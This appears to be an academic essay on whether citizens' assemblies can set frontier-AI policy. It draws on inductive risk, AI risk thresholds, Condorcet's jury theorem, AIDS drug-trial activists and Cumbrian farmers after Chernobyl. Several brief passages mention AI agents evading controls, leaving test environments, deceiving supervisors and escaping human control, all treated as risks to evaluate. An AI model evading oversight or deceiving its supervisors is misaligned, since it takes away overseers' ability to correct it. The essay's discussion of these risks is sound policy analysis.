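Suppose a government is considering a one-year delay in training more powerful models. Let *r* be how much the delay reduces the chance of a catastrophe, *L* how bad the catastrophe would be, and *D* how bad it would be to lose a year of AI's benefits. If people weigh harms by their probability, the delay is worth taking when *r* × *L* is greater than *D*, or equivalently when *L* ÷ *D* is greater than 1 ÷ *r*.

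If the delay cuts the chance of catastrophe by half a percentage point, *r* is 0.005. The delay is then worth taking if the catastrophe would be at least 200 times as bad as losing the year's benefits. If the delay cuts the chance by only 0.05 percentage points, the catastrophe has to be at least 2,000 times as bad.

Estimating the reduction, *r*, is a job for experts. It depends on what safety researchers could do with the extra year and on how models fail, which people can't learn by reflecting on their values. Citizens should set the ratio of *L* to *D*, because it measures how much of one thing they would give up to avoid another. An assembly that put the ratio at 10,000 would want the delay under either estimate of *r*, and one that put it at 100 would reject it under either. Only an assembly whose ratio fell between 200 and 2,000 would need the experts to settle which estimate was right.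 The ratio should also stay valid longer than any estimate of *r*, which new models could make obsolete within months.

This example shows the division-of-labour view at its most attractive, but the ratio citizens must supply depends partly on facts. Suppose AI would find treatments that save a million lives a year, so a year's delay would mean a million more deaths. If people count only deaths, a catastrophe that killed 100 million would be 100 times as bad as the delay, and the delay would not be justified even on the larger estimate. A catastrophe that killed all eight billion people would be 8,000 times as bad, and the delay would be justified on both estimates. Citizens can't give a sensible ratio until they know which catastrophe the experts had in mind and how many patients the treatments would save.

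The formula also contains a value judgment, because it treats a 0.5% chance of eight billion deaths as equivalent to 40 million certain deaths. Some people think nobody may impose even a small chance of ending humanity for the sake of faster progress, and would reject the calculation. Others think patients who are already ill have a stronger claim than people who might die in a future disaster. Christiano's basic aims allow both positions, since they include limits on what a state may do. But an expert who starts with the formula has already decided how to weigh the risk before the citizens have discussed it.

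### Facts that science cannot supply

The experts' number is also open to doubt. In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), the nuclear physicist Alvin Weinberg gave the name "trans-science" to questions of fact that can be stated in scientific terms but that science cannot answer. One of his examples is whether a very low dose of radiation causes mutations in mice. If the effect is proportional to the dose, 150 millirems would raise the mutation rate by half a percent. Testing that directly at the 95% confidence level would take about eight billion mice.

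His other main example, the risk of a catastrophic nuclear reactor accident, is closer to AI. Engineers had calculated the chance at perhaps one in ten million per reactor per year. Checking that figure directly would require building 1,000 reactors and running them for 10,000 years. The engineers got it by combining the known failure rates of individual parts, but they could not prove that they had thought of every way a reactor could fail.

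The 0.5 in the delay example is this sort of number. If the chance of catastrophe were 5% without the delay and 4.5% with it, detecting the difference by ordinary statistical standards would take about 28,000 worlds that delayed and 28,000 that did not. AI specialists are also worse placed than Weinberg's engineers, who had test records for bearings and transistors, because nobody has comparable records of how often a highly capable model will deceive the people supervising it.

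A letter to the journal *Minerva*, also titled *Science and Trans-Science*, objected that Weinberg had confused questions science can never answer with those it cannot answer yet. In the case of AI, researchers can find out how often a particular model disobeys an instruction to stay within a test environment if they have enough time and money, and a delay would give them more of both. But they may never be able to measure the total effect of a delay on the chance of catastrophe.

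Weinberg thought that scientists could answer trans-scientific questions no more definitely than lawyers, politicians or anyone else, though they still know a good deal about the related facts. He did not conclude that lay people estimate the answers better. He thought scientists have a special duty to say where the science stops, and noticed that they rarely did so. In a bitter dispute about low-level radiation, for example, neither side would admit that the question was unresolvable. He wanted the public in the debate partly because outsiders force experts to say which questions science cannot answer.

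He acknowledged that public discussion makes an unlikely accident seem more plausible than the experts who first described it intended, and he thought this had helped to load American reactors with one safety system after another. He still judged the result an advantage. In the Soviet Union, by comparison, the public had no such voice, and pressurised-water reactors had until recently lacked containment shells. He could not tell how far the American debate had influenced the later Soviet decision to add them.

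So "facts" in the delay example covers both test results and the overall chance of catastrophe. Experts have earned deference on what the tests show, but their estimates of that chance are judgments informed by the tests. A panel that treats both kinds of statement alike will give the estimates too much weight.

### How much evidence is enough

A different argument applies even where researchers can run the experiment. In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists accept or reject hypotheses as part of their job, but evidence never completely proves a hypothesis. They must therefore decide when the evidence is strong enough. That decision depends on how serious a mistake would be, which is an ethical matter. A scientist should want much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch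 of belt buckles is free of defects. Philosophers now call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

Rudner mentioned the Manhattan Project, whose scientists had to satisfy themselves that the first atomic explosion would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction. He wondered how high a probability they had demanded, and whether anyone had consciously considered the question. In a 1959 interview with the novelist Pearl Buck, the physicist Arthur Compton reportedly said that he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million. Several of his colleagues disputed that any such calculation had given a figure above zero. Either way, a few physicists chose the acceptable level of risk for everyone on the planet.

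The philosopher Richard Jeffrey (1956) replied to Rudner that scientists do not accept or reject hypotheses at all, and should instead report probabilities and let others decide what to do. Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that announcing a probability of 0.5% means accepting the hypothesis that it is 0.5%, which again raises the question of how much evidence is enough. This is true in his sense of "accept", but it matters less in practice, because an expert can give a range and say how the estimate would change under different assumptions. An expert who reports "between 0.05 and 0.5 points" has made fewer choices on the panel's behalf than one who reports "about 0.3".

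Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, shows why reporting probabilities does not remove the problem. Scientists make many smaller choices before they have a probability to report, and the public never hears about most of them. Her example is dioxin, a toxic chemical that was regulated partly because of a 1978 rat study. Pathologists examined the study's rat liver slides three times and counted different numbers of tumours. The paper industry requested the last review, in 1990, in which seven specialists settled the classifications by majority vote. Their result led Maine to relax its regulations.

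This can happen without anyone cheating, because some slides were borderline and a pathologist still had to classify them. Calling them all harmless would avoid false alarms but miss some cancers, which could leave the public with too little protection. Calling them all cancerous would catch those cancers but raise false alarms, which could burden industry unnecessarily. Hiding which rats had received the dioxin would normally reduce the problem, but the livers of the heavily dosed rats showed other damage that a pathologist would recognise.

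The biggest choice was how to interpret the results. Some toxicologists assume that a poison does no harm below a certain dose. Others assume that any dose carries some risk of cancer, which shrinks as the dose falls. With 50 female rats at each dose, the study could not detect an effect on one rat in a hundred, so it could not show which assumption was right. Countries that assumed a safe dose allowed about 100 times as much dioxin as countries that did not. Douglas thinks scientists should weigh the consequences of being wrong when they choose between such assumptions, but should not treat wanting something to be true as evidence for it.

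MacGillivray (2019) argues that risk regulators mostly measure risks and describe uncertainty instead of testing hypotheses, so the people who weigh evidence and choose models should aim only to match reality. Values should come in openly later, when the decision is analysed. This is a useful discipline, and the dioxin debate would have been better if every agency had published its results under both assumptions. But an analyst still has to decide which assumptions are worth testing, and aiming to match reality doesn't settle how many caveats to add before a report becomes too vague to use.

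American government advice moved in the same direction as the philosophers. In 1983 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, told federal agencies to keep risk assessment, the science of how dangerous something is, distinct from risk management, which is deciding what to do about it. The council's *Issues in Risk Assessment* (1993) recalls that the earlier report asked for a conceptual distinction, along with published assessments and review by outside scientists. By 1996, in the National Academies' *Understanding Risk*, the council was describing "value-laden judgments" in the process of summarising a risk. Its committee found them at every step, from stating the problem and selecting the options to gathering and combining the information. It recommended that analysis alternate with discussion with affected citizens.

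The 1996 committee had in mind people with a stake in the decision, such as those who live near a waste site, whereas most members of a panel chosen by lot will have no special connection to the issue. Still, the list of steps transfers easily to AI. For example, if an analyst compares only a one-year delay with no delay, citizens won't get to vote on letting training continue under outside inspection unless somebody in the room thinks of it.

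### Inside an AI danger threshold

AI developers publish frameworks that define how dangerous a model must be before it needs stronger safeguards. In OpenAI's April 2025 version, a model reaches the "High" level for biological and chemical risk if it gives novices "meaningful" help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Deciding what counts as "meaningful" requires a value judgment. Engineers can measure how much a model helps, but whether that is too much depends on how bad an attack would be and how useful the model is to everyone else.

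The measurement involves choices of the kind Douglas describes. In a hypothetical trial, 20 novices try a laboratory planning task with an AI model and 20 try it with only a search engine. Nine succeed with the model and five without it. If the model made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in its favour about one time in six. By the usual scientific standard, which tolerates a false alarm one time in 20, the evaluators would report no significant effect, and the company could release the model. If they tolerated one in five, they would report that the model helps and recommend safeguards. The same results lead to different conclusions depending on how the evaluators weigh an unnecessary delay against a missed danger.

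Evaluators also have to decide who counts as a novice, how hard to try to get round the model's refusals, and whether a borderline transcript shows an agent evading its controls or just misunderstanding an instruction. Under a company's own framework, the company makes these choices. A false alarm mostly hurts the company, while a missed danger mostly hurts outsiders, so it would be surprising if the company always struck the balance that the public would want. Companies do sometimes choose caution. In May 2025 Anthropic hadn't established that Claude Opus 4 had crossed its threshold, but it applied stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule that out. That decision also depended on a judgment about which mistake would be worse.

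Citizens could contribute to that judgment without learning any statistics. If an assembly decided that wrongly releasing a dangerous model is ten times as bad as wrongly holding back a harmless one, it would follow that a company should hold a model back whenever the chance that it is dangerous exceeds one in eleven, or about 9%. Evaluators could design their tests around that figure instead of taking their tolerance for error from scientific convention. The assembly could not weigh the errors for every transcript, so it would have to set a general policy and let independent reviewers check whether evaluators followed it.

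### Who would set a numerical limit

A more direct approach is to state how much risk is too much. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) distinguish this from the usual practice of listing dangerous abilities. Under a risk threshold, for example, a model might not be allowed to raise the chance of a cyberattack causing a given amount of damage by more than a set number of percentage points. They consider these thresholds more principled but harder to apply, since nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably. They therefore recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to decide which abilities should trigger safeguards, and base day-to-day decisions mainly on those abilities. They think regulators are ultimately the most legitimate people to set the level.

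Other industries have long used numerical limits on acceptable risk. Douglas reports that American regulators treated an added lifetime cancer risk of one in a million as acceptable for some chemicals. In 2025, Max Tegmark urged AI companies to calculate and publish the chance of losing control of an advanced system, as Manhattan Project scientists had calculated the chance that a nuclear test would ignite the atmosphere. Experts could supply that estimate, but someone would still have to decide what chance is low enough, as Compton reportedly did by himself.

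Governments have so far left much of this to the companies. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies committed to setting their own thresholds for intolerable risk, with input from "trusted actors" that include their home governments where appropriate. California's 2025 law on frontier AI defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than a billion dollars of damage. The law sets no threshold for how likely a catastrophe must be, only that the risk be "foreseeable and material".

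An assembly could help to supply the missing number, but only if experts helped its members understand what the number means. Suppose members decided that a 1% annual chance of catastrophe was tolerable for each company. If ten companies each ran that risk independently, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be nearly 10% in a year and about 63% over ten years. Few people who agreed to 1% would have meant to accept a risk that high. Members could be clear about their values and still set a badly wrong threshold because they misunderstood what the figure applied to.

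Weinberg's problem applies here too. If nobody can tell a one-in-a-thousand risk from a one-in-ten-thousand risk, a company can meet either limit by choosing a favourable estimate. A strict numerical limit could then protect the public less than a vaguer rule about abilities that evaluators can test. Anyone who asks a panel for a number should therefore also ask it who must prove what when the estimates are uncertain. Requiring a developer to show that a model is safe enough gives a very different result from requiring a regulator to show that it isn't, and the choice between them is largely a question of values.

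### How much of the view survives

None of this gives experts any special skill in weighing lives against one another. Citizens should still choose between a ratio of 200 and one of 2,000, and inductive risk gives them more to decide, because some expert judgments that seemed purely factual also depend on values.

It is hard to defend having experts settle the facts before citizens consider the values, because an assembly that hears only a final estimate is relying on the experts' choice of harms, options and tolerance for error. A better arrangement would consult citizens at least twice. They could first say which harms matter most to them and which mistakes they most want to avoid. Experts would then base their analysis on those answers and publish how the results change under competing assumptions, before citizens decide on the trade-off. This would take longer, which is a real drawback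 in this field.

The corrected version of the view also requires more of the members. Instead of simply accepting the experts' estimate and applying their own values, they have to notice when an estimate depends on an assumption that somebody could reasonably reject, and ask what happens if that assumption is wrong. This is still far less demanding than learning to build or test a model. A panel could often do it with a few standard questions, and it can ignore the dispute when every serious assumption leads to the same decision. But the view no longer entirely avoids the competence objection, because a panel that cannot tell an expert's measurements from the expert's judgments may unknowingly approve value choices.

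## The case that lay people know things experts miss

On the division-of-labour view, experts supply the facts and citizens set the priorities. Some defenders of assemblies think citizens may have something to add on the facts too. They have two arguments for this, which they often mix. The first is that a large, varied group may find the right answer more often than a few clever people, even if each member is a mediocre judge. The second is that people who live with a disease, a landscape or a machine learn things about it that specialists have never studied. The two arguments support different kinds of panel on AI, because a lottery is a good way to get variety but a poor way to find people with a particular experience.

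### The jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the classic argument for large groups in 1785. Suppose the members of a group independently judge a question with one right and one wrong answer, and each has the same better-than-even chance of being right. Condorcet showed that the majority is then more likely to be right than any single member, and that its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

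If three people are each independently right 55% of the time, the chance that all three are right is 0.55 × 0.55 × 0.55, or 16.6%. The chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.55 × 0.55 × 0.45, or 40.8%, since any of the three could be the one who is wrong. So the majority is right about 57% of the time, slightly more often than each person alone. That rises to 63% with eleven people, about 84% with 101, and about 99.9% with 1,001. Individual mistakes fall on both sides and mostly cancel, leaving the small tendency towards the truth that everyone shares.

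Majority voting also amplifies a small tendency towards error. If each person is right 45% of the time, a majority of 101 is right only about 16% of the time, and a bigger group does worse. Defenders of assemblies therefore need some reason to think that members are more likely to be right than wrong on the question in front of them. Nobody knows if this holds for questions like whether a year's pause would make an AI catastrophe less likely. One widespread misconception, such as that a dangerous AI system would have to be a robot, could make most people more likely to be wrong.

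The theorem doesn't favour lay people as such, either. A majority of 101 people who are each right 55% of the time does slightly better than one expert who is right 80% of the time, but a majority of eleven such experts would be right almost 99% of the time. Anyone who prefers the lay panel has to argue that the experts don't judge independently, since eleven experts who always agree are right no more often than one. That is plausible for AI, because researchers in the field read the same papers and many have worked for the same few companies.

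Members of a citizens' assembly don't judge independently either, since they all hear the same briefing. Suppose the briefing is sound three times in four, and members are right 60% of the time after a sound briefing and 40% of the time after a misleading one. Each member is right 55% of the time overall, as before. But a majority of 101 members is now right about 74% of the time, instead of the 84% it would reach if they judged independently, because a bad briefing pushes everyone in the same direction and their mistakes no longer cancel out. Adding members barely helps, since a panel of 1,001 would reach only 75% and no panel could do better when one briefing in four is bad.

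Briefing members can still help. If each member would have been right only 45% of the time without the briefing, it has raised the panel's chance of being right from 16% to 74%. But the panel can't be much more reliable than whoever chose the speakers, however many citizens attend. Organisers could reduce the problem by having separate groups hear different witnesses, or by asking members to write down a judgment before the discussion starts, so that a confident person at one table doesn't settle the matter for everyone.

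The theorem is also a poor model of an assembly because Condorcet's voters never talk to each other, while the point of an assembly is that members exchange reasons. In *Democratic Reason* (2013), Landemore therefore uses the jury theorem mainly to defend majority voting, and relies on a different piece of mathematics for discussion.

### Does diversity beat ability?

Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, imagine an organisation that tests 1,000 applicants for a job solving a hard problem. All are capable, scoring between 60% and 90%. The organisation could hire the 20 with the best scores or 20 at random. Hong and Page argue that under certain conditions the random 20 will do better, because the best scorers tend to approach the problem in the same way and get stuck in the same places.

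They tested the idea on a computer, with simulated searchers looking for a high value among 2,000 points arranged in a circle. Each point had a random value between 0 and 100, and each searcher had three step lengths. One with steps of 1, 4 and 11 would look one point ahead, then four, then eleven, move whenever it found a higher value, and stop when none of the three steps led to an improvement. The next searcher then started from that point, and the team finished when none of its members could find a higher value.

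With steps of up to 12 points, teams of the ten best individual searchers reached an average value of 92.56, and teams of ten random searchers reached 94.53. The random teams' lead grew when steps could be as long as 20 points, where they averaged 96.08 and the best searchers averaged 93.52. The lead shrank when teams had 20 members instead of ten. The best searchers had similar step lengths, so where one of them got stuck, the others often did too.

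Hong and Page also proved that a large enough random group of searchers can outperform a group of the top performers from an enormous pool. They assume that every searcher sometimes fails, that whenever one gets stuck short of the best solution somebody else can improve on it, and that one searcher is better than all the others. The random group will then include everyone it needs to always find the best solution. The top performers will be near-copies of the best searcher, so their group will fail where that searcher fails.

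Landemore sees this as a reason to involve many people in a decision, and to choose them at random when a country is too big for everyone to take part. She argues that elections narrow the range of people involved. The Nation quotes her recent claim that they "oversample and empower the extroverted, the confident, and the downright arrogant and entitled." If she is right, a legislature may contain many able people who think alike.

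The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), criticized both halves of Hong and Page's work. She found that their theorem is false as stated, because two solutions can have the same value. The error is easy to repair, but she thinks the repaired theorem is trivial. She illustrates this with six problem-solvers, one for each face of a die. Fifty rolls produce a group that almost certainly includes all six. Ten thousand rolls, followed by a choice of the best fifty, produce fifty copies of the single best problem-solver. Hong and Page have already assumed that all six together never fail, that the best one alone sometimes does, and that in their model any number of copies of a searcher do no better than one. So the random group wins only because it includes all six, while the other group is one problem-solver repeated fifty times. Real groups are different,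 because an employer can't hire fifty copies of one applicant, and fifty real people would at least divide up the work.

Thompson repeated the computer experiment and got the same result, but she disagreed about the cause. If diversity explained the random teams' success, the most diverse teams should have done best. She built teams of ten that were as diverse as Hong and Page's measure allowed, and they did worse than the median of 200 random teams. She thinks the experiment shows only that adding randomness can make a search more effective, which computer scientists have known for decades.

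Kuehn (2017), in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, replied that Thompson's mathematical objections are wrong, misleading or irrelevant, and that she misunderstands how social scientists use mathematics. But he thinks her point about randomness is valuable for theorists of democracy. An assembly chosen by lot is a random group, so it could gain from randomness whether or not diversity is the reason. Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022), in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, reran the models and concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models give no reliable evidence of when.

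A simpler reason not to rely on the experiment in a debate about frontier AI is that its searchers differed little in ability. In a typical run that Hong and Page report, the best searcher scored 87.3 by itself and the worst scored 84.3, so choosing a team at random barely lowered its members' ability. The gap between a safety researcher and a randomly chosen citizen is much larger on most technical questions about AI. The searchers also all have the same goal and can identify a better solution as soon as they reach it. People who disagree about how to weigh possible cures against the risk of catastrophe don't share a goal in that sense, and nobody can immediately check whether one AI policy is better than another.

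Hong and Page's model concerns diversity in how people represent a problem and search for solutions, whereas a lottery balances demographic traits such as age and sex. They accept that age, sex and background may influence how people think, but warn that groups with varied backgrounds often have more conflict and less trust. Organisers who match a panel to the census hope that people with different backgrounds will also think differently, which is often true but doesn't follow from the theorem.

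A modest version of the argument holds without the mathematics. People with similar training overlook similar things, and somebody with a different background may notice one of them, such as a policy option that the analysts left out. This is a good reason to add outsiders to a group of experts, but a much weaker reason to replace the experts.

### AIDS patients and drug trials

The argument from experience has better evidence, mostly from medicine and the environment. In *The Construction of Lay Expertise* (1995), the sociologist Steven Epstein describes how American AIDS activists taught themselves enough science to change how researchers tested drugs.

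Many of the AIDS activists started out knowing almost no science. Mark Harrington had studied German art and film and was writing scripts for a film company when he joined the protest group ACT UP. He stayed up one night listing every word he needed to understand, and the list grew into a fifty-page glossary for other members. Brenda Lein, an activist in San Francisco, took home a stack of papers about a foot high and had to read it about ten times before she understood any of it. Activists usually began with one trial that researchers had asked patients to join, then learned how the drug was supposed to work, how the virus reproduced and how the government approved medicines.

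Anthony Fauci, who directed the government institute responsible for AIDS research, said that some AIDS activists had no idea what they were talking about, while others were more brilliant than some of the scientists. Douglas Richman, a virologist, said that Harrington's first lecture to researchers was so inaccurate that he would have punished a medical student for it, but that Harrington later became an important contributor. By the mid-1990s, activists were full voting members of the committees that oversaw AIDS drug development at the National Institutes of Health.

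Their most useful knowledge was about how patients behave. Researchers wanted participants who were as alike as possible, so they excluded people who had taken certain drugs before or were taking others. Terry Sutton, who was at risk of going blind from an infection, thought a drug being tested might save his sight, but he could not join the trial because he had already tried another drug. He said his roommate was putting off treatment to stay eligible for a better trial later. Others lied about their medicines to get in, or broke the rules once they had joined. Rules meant to keep the data clean were making it unreliable. Nobody could have learned this from the protocol, but patients knew it because they and their friends were behaving this way.

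The activists also had allies among specialists, who were already arguing about how to design trials. In 1983 Alvan Feinstein, an authority on clinical trials at Yale, had distinguished "fastidious" trials, which use uniform patients to get a clean answer, from "pragmatic" ones, which try to resemble ordinary medical practice. Activists took the pragmatic side and demanded broader entry rules, permission for participants to take other medicines, and a wider mix of patients. The last demand was about fairness as well as science. *Impure Science* (Epstein 1996) reports that Black and Latino people made up 42% of adult AIDS patients in the United States but only 20% of participants in the main government trials, and that people who injected drugs made up 28% of cases and 11% of participants.

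In October 1990 the *New England Journal of Medicine* published two articles that accepted much of what the activists wanted. David Byar, a co-author of one of them, said statisticians had already known most of it, but that "if they knew it, they weren't using it." The ethicist Robert Levine came to oppose rules that excluded whole groups of patients over abnormal test results, and admitted that the problem hadn't occurred to him until Harrington explained it. This is one of the clearest examples of lay people supplying something experts had missed, though part of what they supplied was pressure to use what some experts already knew.

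The activists' record on access to drugs is more mixed. Their fight to get experimental drugs to dying patients quickly led to Parallel Track, which supplied drugs to people outside the trials, and to accelerated approval, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) formalised in 1992. Accelerated approval let a company sell a drug based on laboratory measures, such as a rise in the immune cells that the virus destroys, if these were reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company had to promise to find out afterwards whether patients did better.

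*Access versus answers* (Harrington 1996) gives an insider's account of what went wrong. The FDA approved a drug called ddC, for use alongside the older drug AZT, after a trial in which the combination appeared to raise immune cell counts. The trial divided 56 patients among six doses and had no control group. Roche, the manufacturer, never carried out the follow-up studies it had promised. In 1993 a larger trial found the combination no better than AZT alone for patients who had already taken AZT. The head of one buyers' club, a group that obtained unapproved drugs for patients, estimated that as many as ten thousand Americans were taking bootleg ddC by late 1991, before the approval. When the FDA tested some of the pills, it found they contained anywhere from nothing to ten times the recommended dose.

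In June 1994 Harrington's organisation, the Treatment Action Group, and three others asked the FDA not to invite an early application for saquinavir, another Roche drug. Fewer than 300 patients had taken it, none for as long as six months. Peter Staley, a founder of the group, recalled in POZ, a magazine about HIV, that no AIDS activist had ever before said "not so fast" about approving a drug. *Let's Not Be Too Hasty* (Time, 1994) quotes another member, Spencer Cox, as saying "We were naive." The group wanted a trial with 18,000 participants, half of them on a placebo along with standard care, a design that activists had denounced as unethical a few years earlier.

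Many other activists were furious, and at an FDA hearing that September, speaker after speaker feared losing accelerated approval (Los Angeles Times, 1994). Harrington maintains that his group wanted to save the policy by making companies keep their promises. Roche doubled the size of one of its trials to 3,000 patients. Another company, Abbott, tested its drug ritonavir in a trial that used a design from Harrington's group, and in February 1996 announced that the drug had halved the risk of death over six months in people with advanced AIDS. Harrington is not a neutral judge of his own campaign, but the trial produced a much clearer answer about ritonavir than anyone ever got about ddC.

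The activists' experience taught them how trials failed patients, but many of them, like many scientists, overestimated how well a rise in immune cells predicted survival. They corrected the mistake because trial results came back within a few years. By then the leading activists knew far more than most patients did. Epstein notes that the movement divided into "lay expert" and "lay lay" activists, and some members accused the lay experts of losing touch with the people they spoke for. Harrington, by contrast, thought the loudest demands for quick access came from patients with good health care and the latest information, while most people with HIV had neither. The leading activists were mostly white, middle-class, well-educated men who spent years studying a disease that was killing their friends. A lottery would be unlikely to pick such a group, and no organiser could give a panel the same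 motive to study.

### Sheep farmers after Chernobyl

*Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992), by the sociologist Brian Wynne, draws on interviews with sheep farmers in the hills of Cumbria, in the north of England, where thunderstorms dropped radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl reactor in May 1986. The farmers had been experts on hill farming for decades, but few scientists asked them about it.

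Scientists and ministers first said the effects would be negligible. On 20 June the government suddenly banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected areas. Scientists expected the ban to last about three weeks, but after that time the government extended it indefinitely. Within three months the Cumbrian zone shrank from about 500 farms to 150, and those were still under restrictions when Wynne published his study six years later. Britain did not lift its last controls on sheep until 2012, 26 years after the ban began.

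The forecast was wrong because it assumed alkaline clay soil, where caesium binds to the soil and plants can't take it up, so lambs would have eaten it only once. The hills of Cumbria have acid, peaty soil, in which caesium stays mobile. It passed from the soil into the grass and then into the sheep, and the cycle repeated each season.

Meanwhile the scientists gave advice that any hill farmer could see was unworkable. They told farmers to keep lambs on the cleaner valley grass until their radiation levels fell, but valley grass is so scarce in that kind of farming that, as one farmer put it, the flock would reduce it to a desert in days. The scientists also spread bentonite, a mineral that binds caesium, on plots of hillside and fenced in sheep on each plot to compare them. The farmers warned that hill sheep are used to roaming and would lose condition behind fences, which would ruin the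 experiment. The scientists went ahead, then quietly abandoned the experiment for the reason the farmers had given.

These are good examples of expertise that the authorities should have used. But the farmers' knowledge wouldn't have corrected the three-week forecast, since they knew no more than the official scientists about how caesium behaves in peat. Some ecologists told Wynne that they did know how it behaves and had warned the government, but that the physical scientists who dominated the official advisory bodies had ignored them. If the ecologists were right, the government could have avoided its biggest mistake by consulting a wider range of scientists.

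Many farmers also suspected that the caesium came from Sellafield, the nearby nuclear complex, whose owners had kept secret much about a serious fire there in 1957. Scientists insisted that they could tell the two sources apart because fresh fallout from Chernobyl contained about twice as much caesium-137 as caesium-134, while older material from Sellafield contained about ten times as much, since caesium-134 decays faster. The farmers were partly right. Officials later admitted that only about half the caesium on the hills came from Chernobyl and that the rest came from other sources, including the 1957 fire and nuclear weapons tests.

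The farmers reached this conclusion mostly by arguing from the authorities' record. The same scientists had just been wrong twice without admitting it, and the industry had a history of secrecy. One farmer also pointed out that steam from Sellafield's cooling towers hit the hills just where the contamination was worst. Wynne thinks this was a reasonable idea, but no farmer had tested it. Arguing from the authorities' record was a sensible way to decide whom to trust, but it required no knowledge of sheep and couldn't tell the farmers how much of the caesium came from each source. *Woolly thinking in the field*, a sceptical Times Higher Education review of a book that included Wynne's study, considered it hardly surprising that local people struggled with the science and distrusted experts. The review has a point about distrust, which is common and easy to document, but the fencing experiment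 is harder to dismiss.

### Uncertified experts

Local knowledge can also be much more ordinary than in either of these cases. In *Street Science* (2005), Jason Corburn, who studies urban planning and public health, describes Greenpoint and Williamsburg, a heavily polluted part of Brooklyn. The US Environmental Protection Agency was estimating how much toxic material residents took in from all sources, including food, using standard assumptions about diet. Its scientists knew how to calculate the danger from contaminated fish, but they didn't know anyone was eating them until residents pointed out that many poor and immigrant families ate fish they caught in the East River. A neighbourhood group interviewed the people fishing there, and the agency took the fish into account.

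In *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans objected to the lesson that many of their colleagues had drawn from cases like Wynne's. They argued that the Cumbrian farmers were experts on hill sheep who had no certificates, not lay people in the relevant sense. The authorities should have listened to them for the same reason they should listen to any expert, and the case is not evidence either way about whether the general public can judge technical questions. Calling the farmers "lay experts" hides this, because it suggests that being members of the public qualified them.

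Collins and Evans distinguish two kinds of expertise, the ability to contribute to a field and the ability to talk competently with those who do. The farmers could contribute knowledge about sheep but could not talk competently with the scientists about radiation, so somebody should have translated between them. Harrington and the other leading AIDS activists gained the second kind of expertise by learning the language of virology. Collins and Evans would let anyone with either kind of relevant expertise, certified or not, into the technical part of a decision. Everyone else would have a say in the political part.

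This reply seems right about the farmers, and mostly right about the activists. It fits the Brooklyn case less well, because knowing that the neighbours eat fish from the river takes no special skill. Anyone who lives there can point it out if they are in the room when a scientist makes the wrong assumption. But even in Brooklyn the useful people were the residents of one polluted neighbourhood, and a national lottery would probably have missed all of them.

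### Who is in the farmers' position on AI

A few groups know things about frontier AI that its developers may not. Programmers and customer service workers who check the output of AI agents all day learn which mistakes the agents make and which ones a tired reviewer misses. Heavy users learn how a model behaves over hundreds of conversations, and some of the people best at getting around its safeguards are hobbyists. Laboratory technicians know how often a procedure fails for reasons that manuals don't mention, which matters for estimating how much a chatbot could help a novice make a biological weapon.

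The closest match to the farmers is probably the people who maintain software that AI agents attack. Volunteers maintain much of the free code that companies and governments depend on. They know how long it takes to fix a flaw, how many users never install the fix, and which important programs have a single unpaid maintainer. To estimate how much damage a swarm of agents could do, an AI researcher needs that information as much as an account of the model's abilities. Some of the engineers who dealt with the Hugging Face incident will also know what it is like to defend a system against such a swarm.

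Most of these people are uncertified experts, and some are simply experts. Programmers and heavy users are common enough to turn up by chance in an assembly chosen by lot, but people with rarer experience, such as maintainers of attacked software, are unlikely to. If one adult in 1,000 has the relevant experience, a panel of 100 has only about a 10% chance of including one. An organiser who wants their knowledge has to invite them as witnesses or give them a place on the advisory board.

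These groups also have less power than AIDS patients had to make anyone listen. Researchers needed AIDS patients to join their trials and follow the rules, so they eventually had to take patients' objections seriously. An AI company can train a model without help from the people who maintain the software the model may later attack. Employees who see problems up close may worry about their jobs and may be bound to secrecy.

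The comparison with AIDS patients is weakest for the harm that worries people most, an AI system permanently escaping human control. The patients were already living with the disease, and within a few years the results of ddC showed them that they had been too hopeful. Nobody has lived through a permanent loss of control over AI, so nobody has learned its warning signs from experience, and someone who uses a chatbot ten hours a day may be no better than anyone else at judging how likely it is. That experience could even mislead them, because a thousand uneventful days with a model are good evidence that it is safe for ordinary work but poor evidence of what a more capable model would do if it had a reason to deceive.

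Yet few of the Cumbrian farmers had managed a flock through heavy fallout either. Their knowledge of sheep and grass mattered because the scientists' remedies depended on both. Remedies for an AI emergency would similarly depend on ordinary workplaces. If officials could order a company to disconnect its models for 72 hours, somebody would need to know what happens in a hospital that relies on them for drug doses and staff rotas. A ward nurse could tell an assembly whether the old paper system still works and how many people on the night shift remember how to use it, though not how likely the emergency is.

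## Whether ordinary people learn and reason well in deliberation

Panel members may bring useful knowledge from their jobs and neighbourhoods, but they have to learn most of what they need about frontier AI at the event. Jason Brennan expects political discussion to make people more biased and less rational, so he would doubt that panel members learn much or use what they learn well. For about thirty years, political scientists have been testing whether people learn and reason well in deliberation, mostly at deliberative polls.

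### How researchers measure learning

Researchers usually give participants a short factual quiz before the event and the same quiz afterwards, and give both quizzes to a control group. Suppose participants rise from 40% correct to 55%, while controls rise from 40% to 43%. Participants improved by 15 points, but controls improved by three without attending, perhaps because the subject was in the news or because the first quiz made them curious. That leaves 12 points that researchers can credit to the event:

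(55 − 40) − (43 − 40) = 12

Subtracting the control group's improvement from the participants' improvement is a fair measure of what deliberation added only if the two groups would have improved equally without deliberating. That is a safe assumption when a lottery decides who attends, but less so when the controls are people who declined the invitation, because they may care less about the subject.

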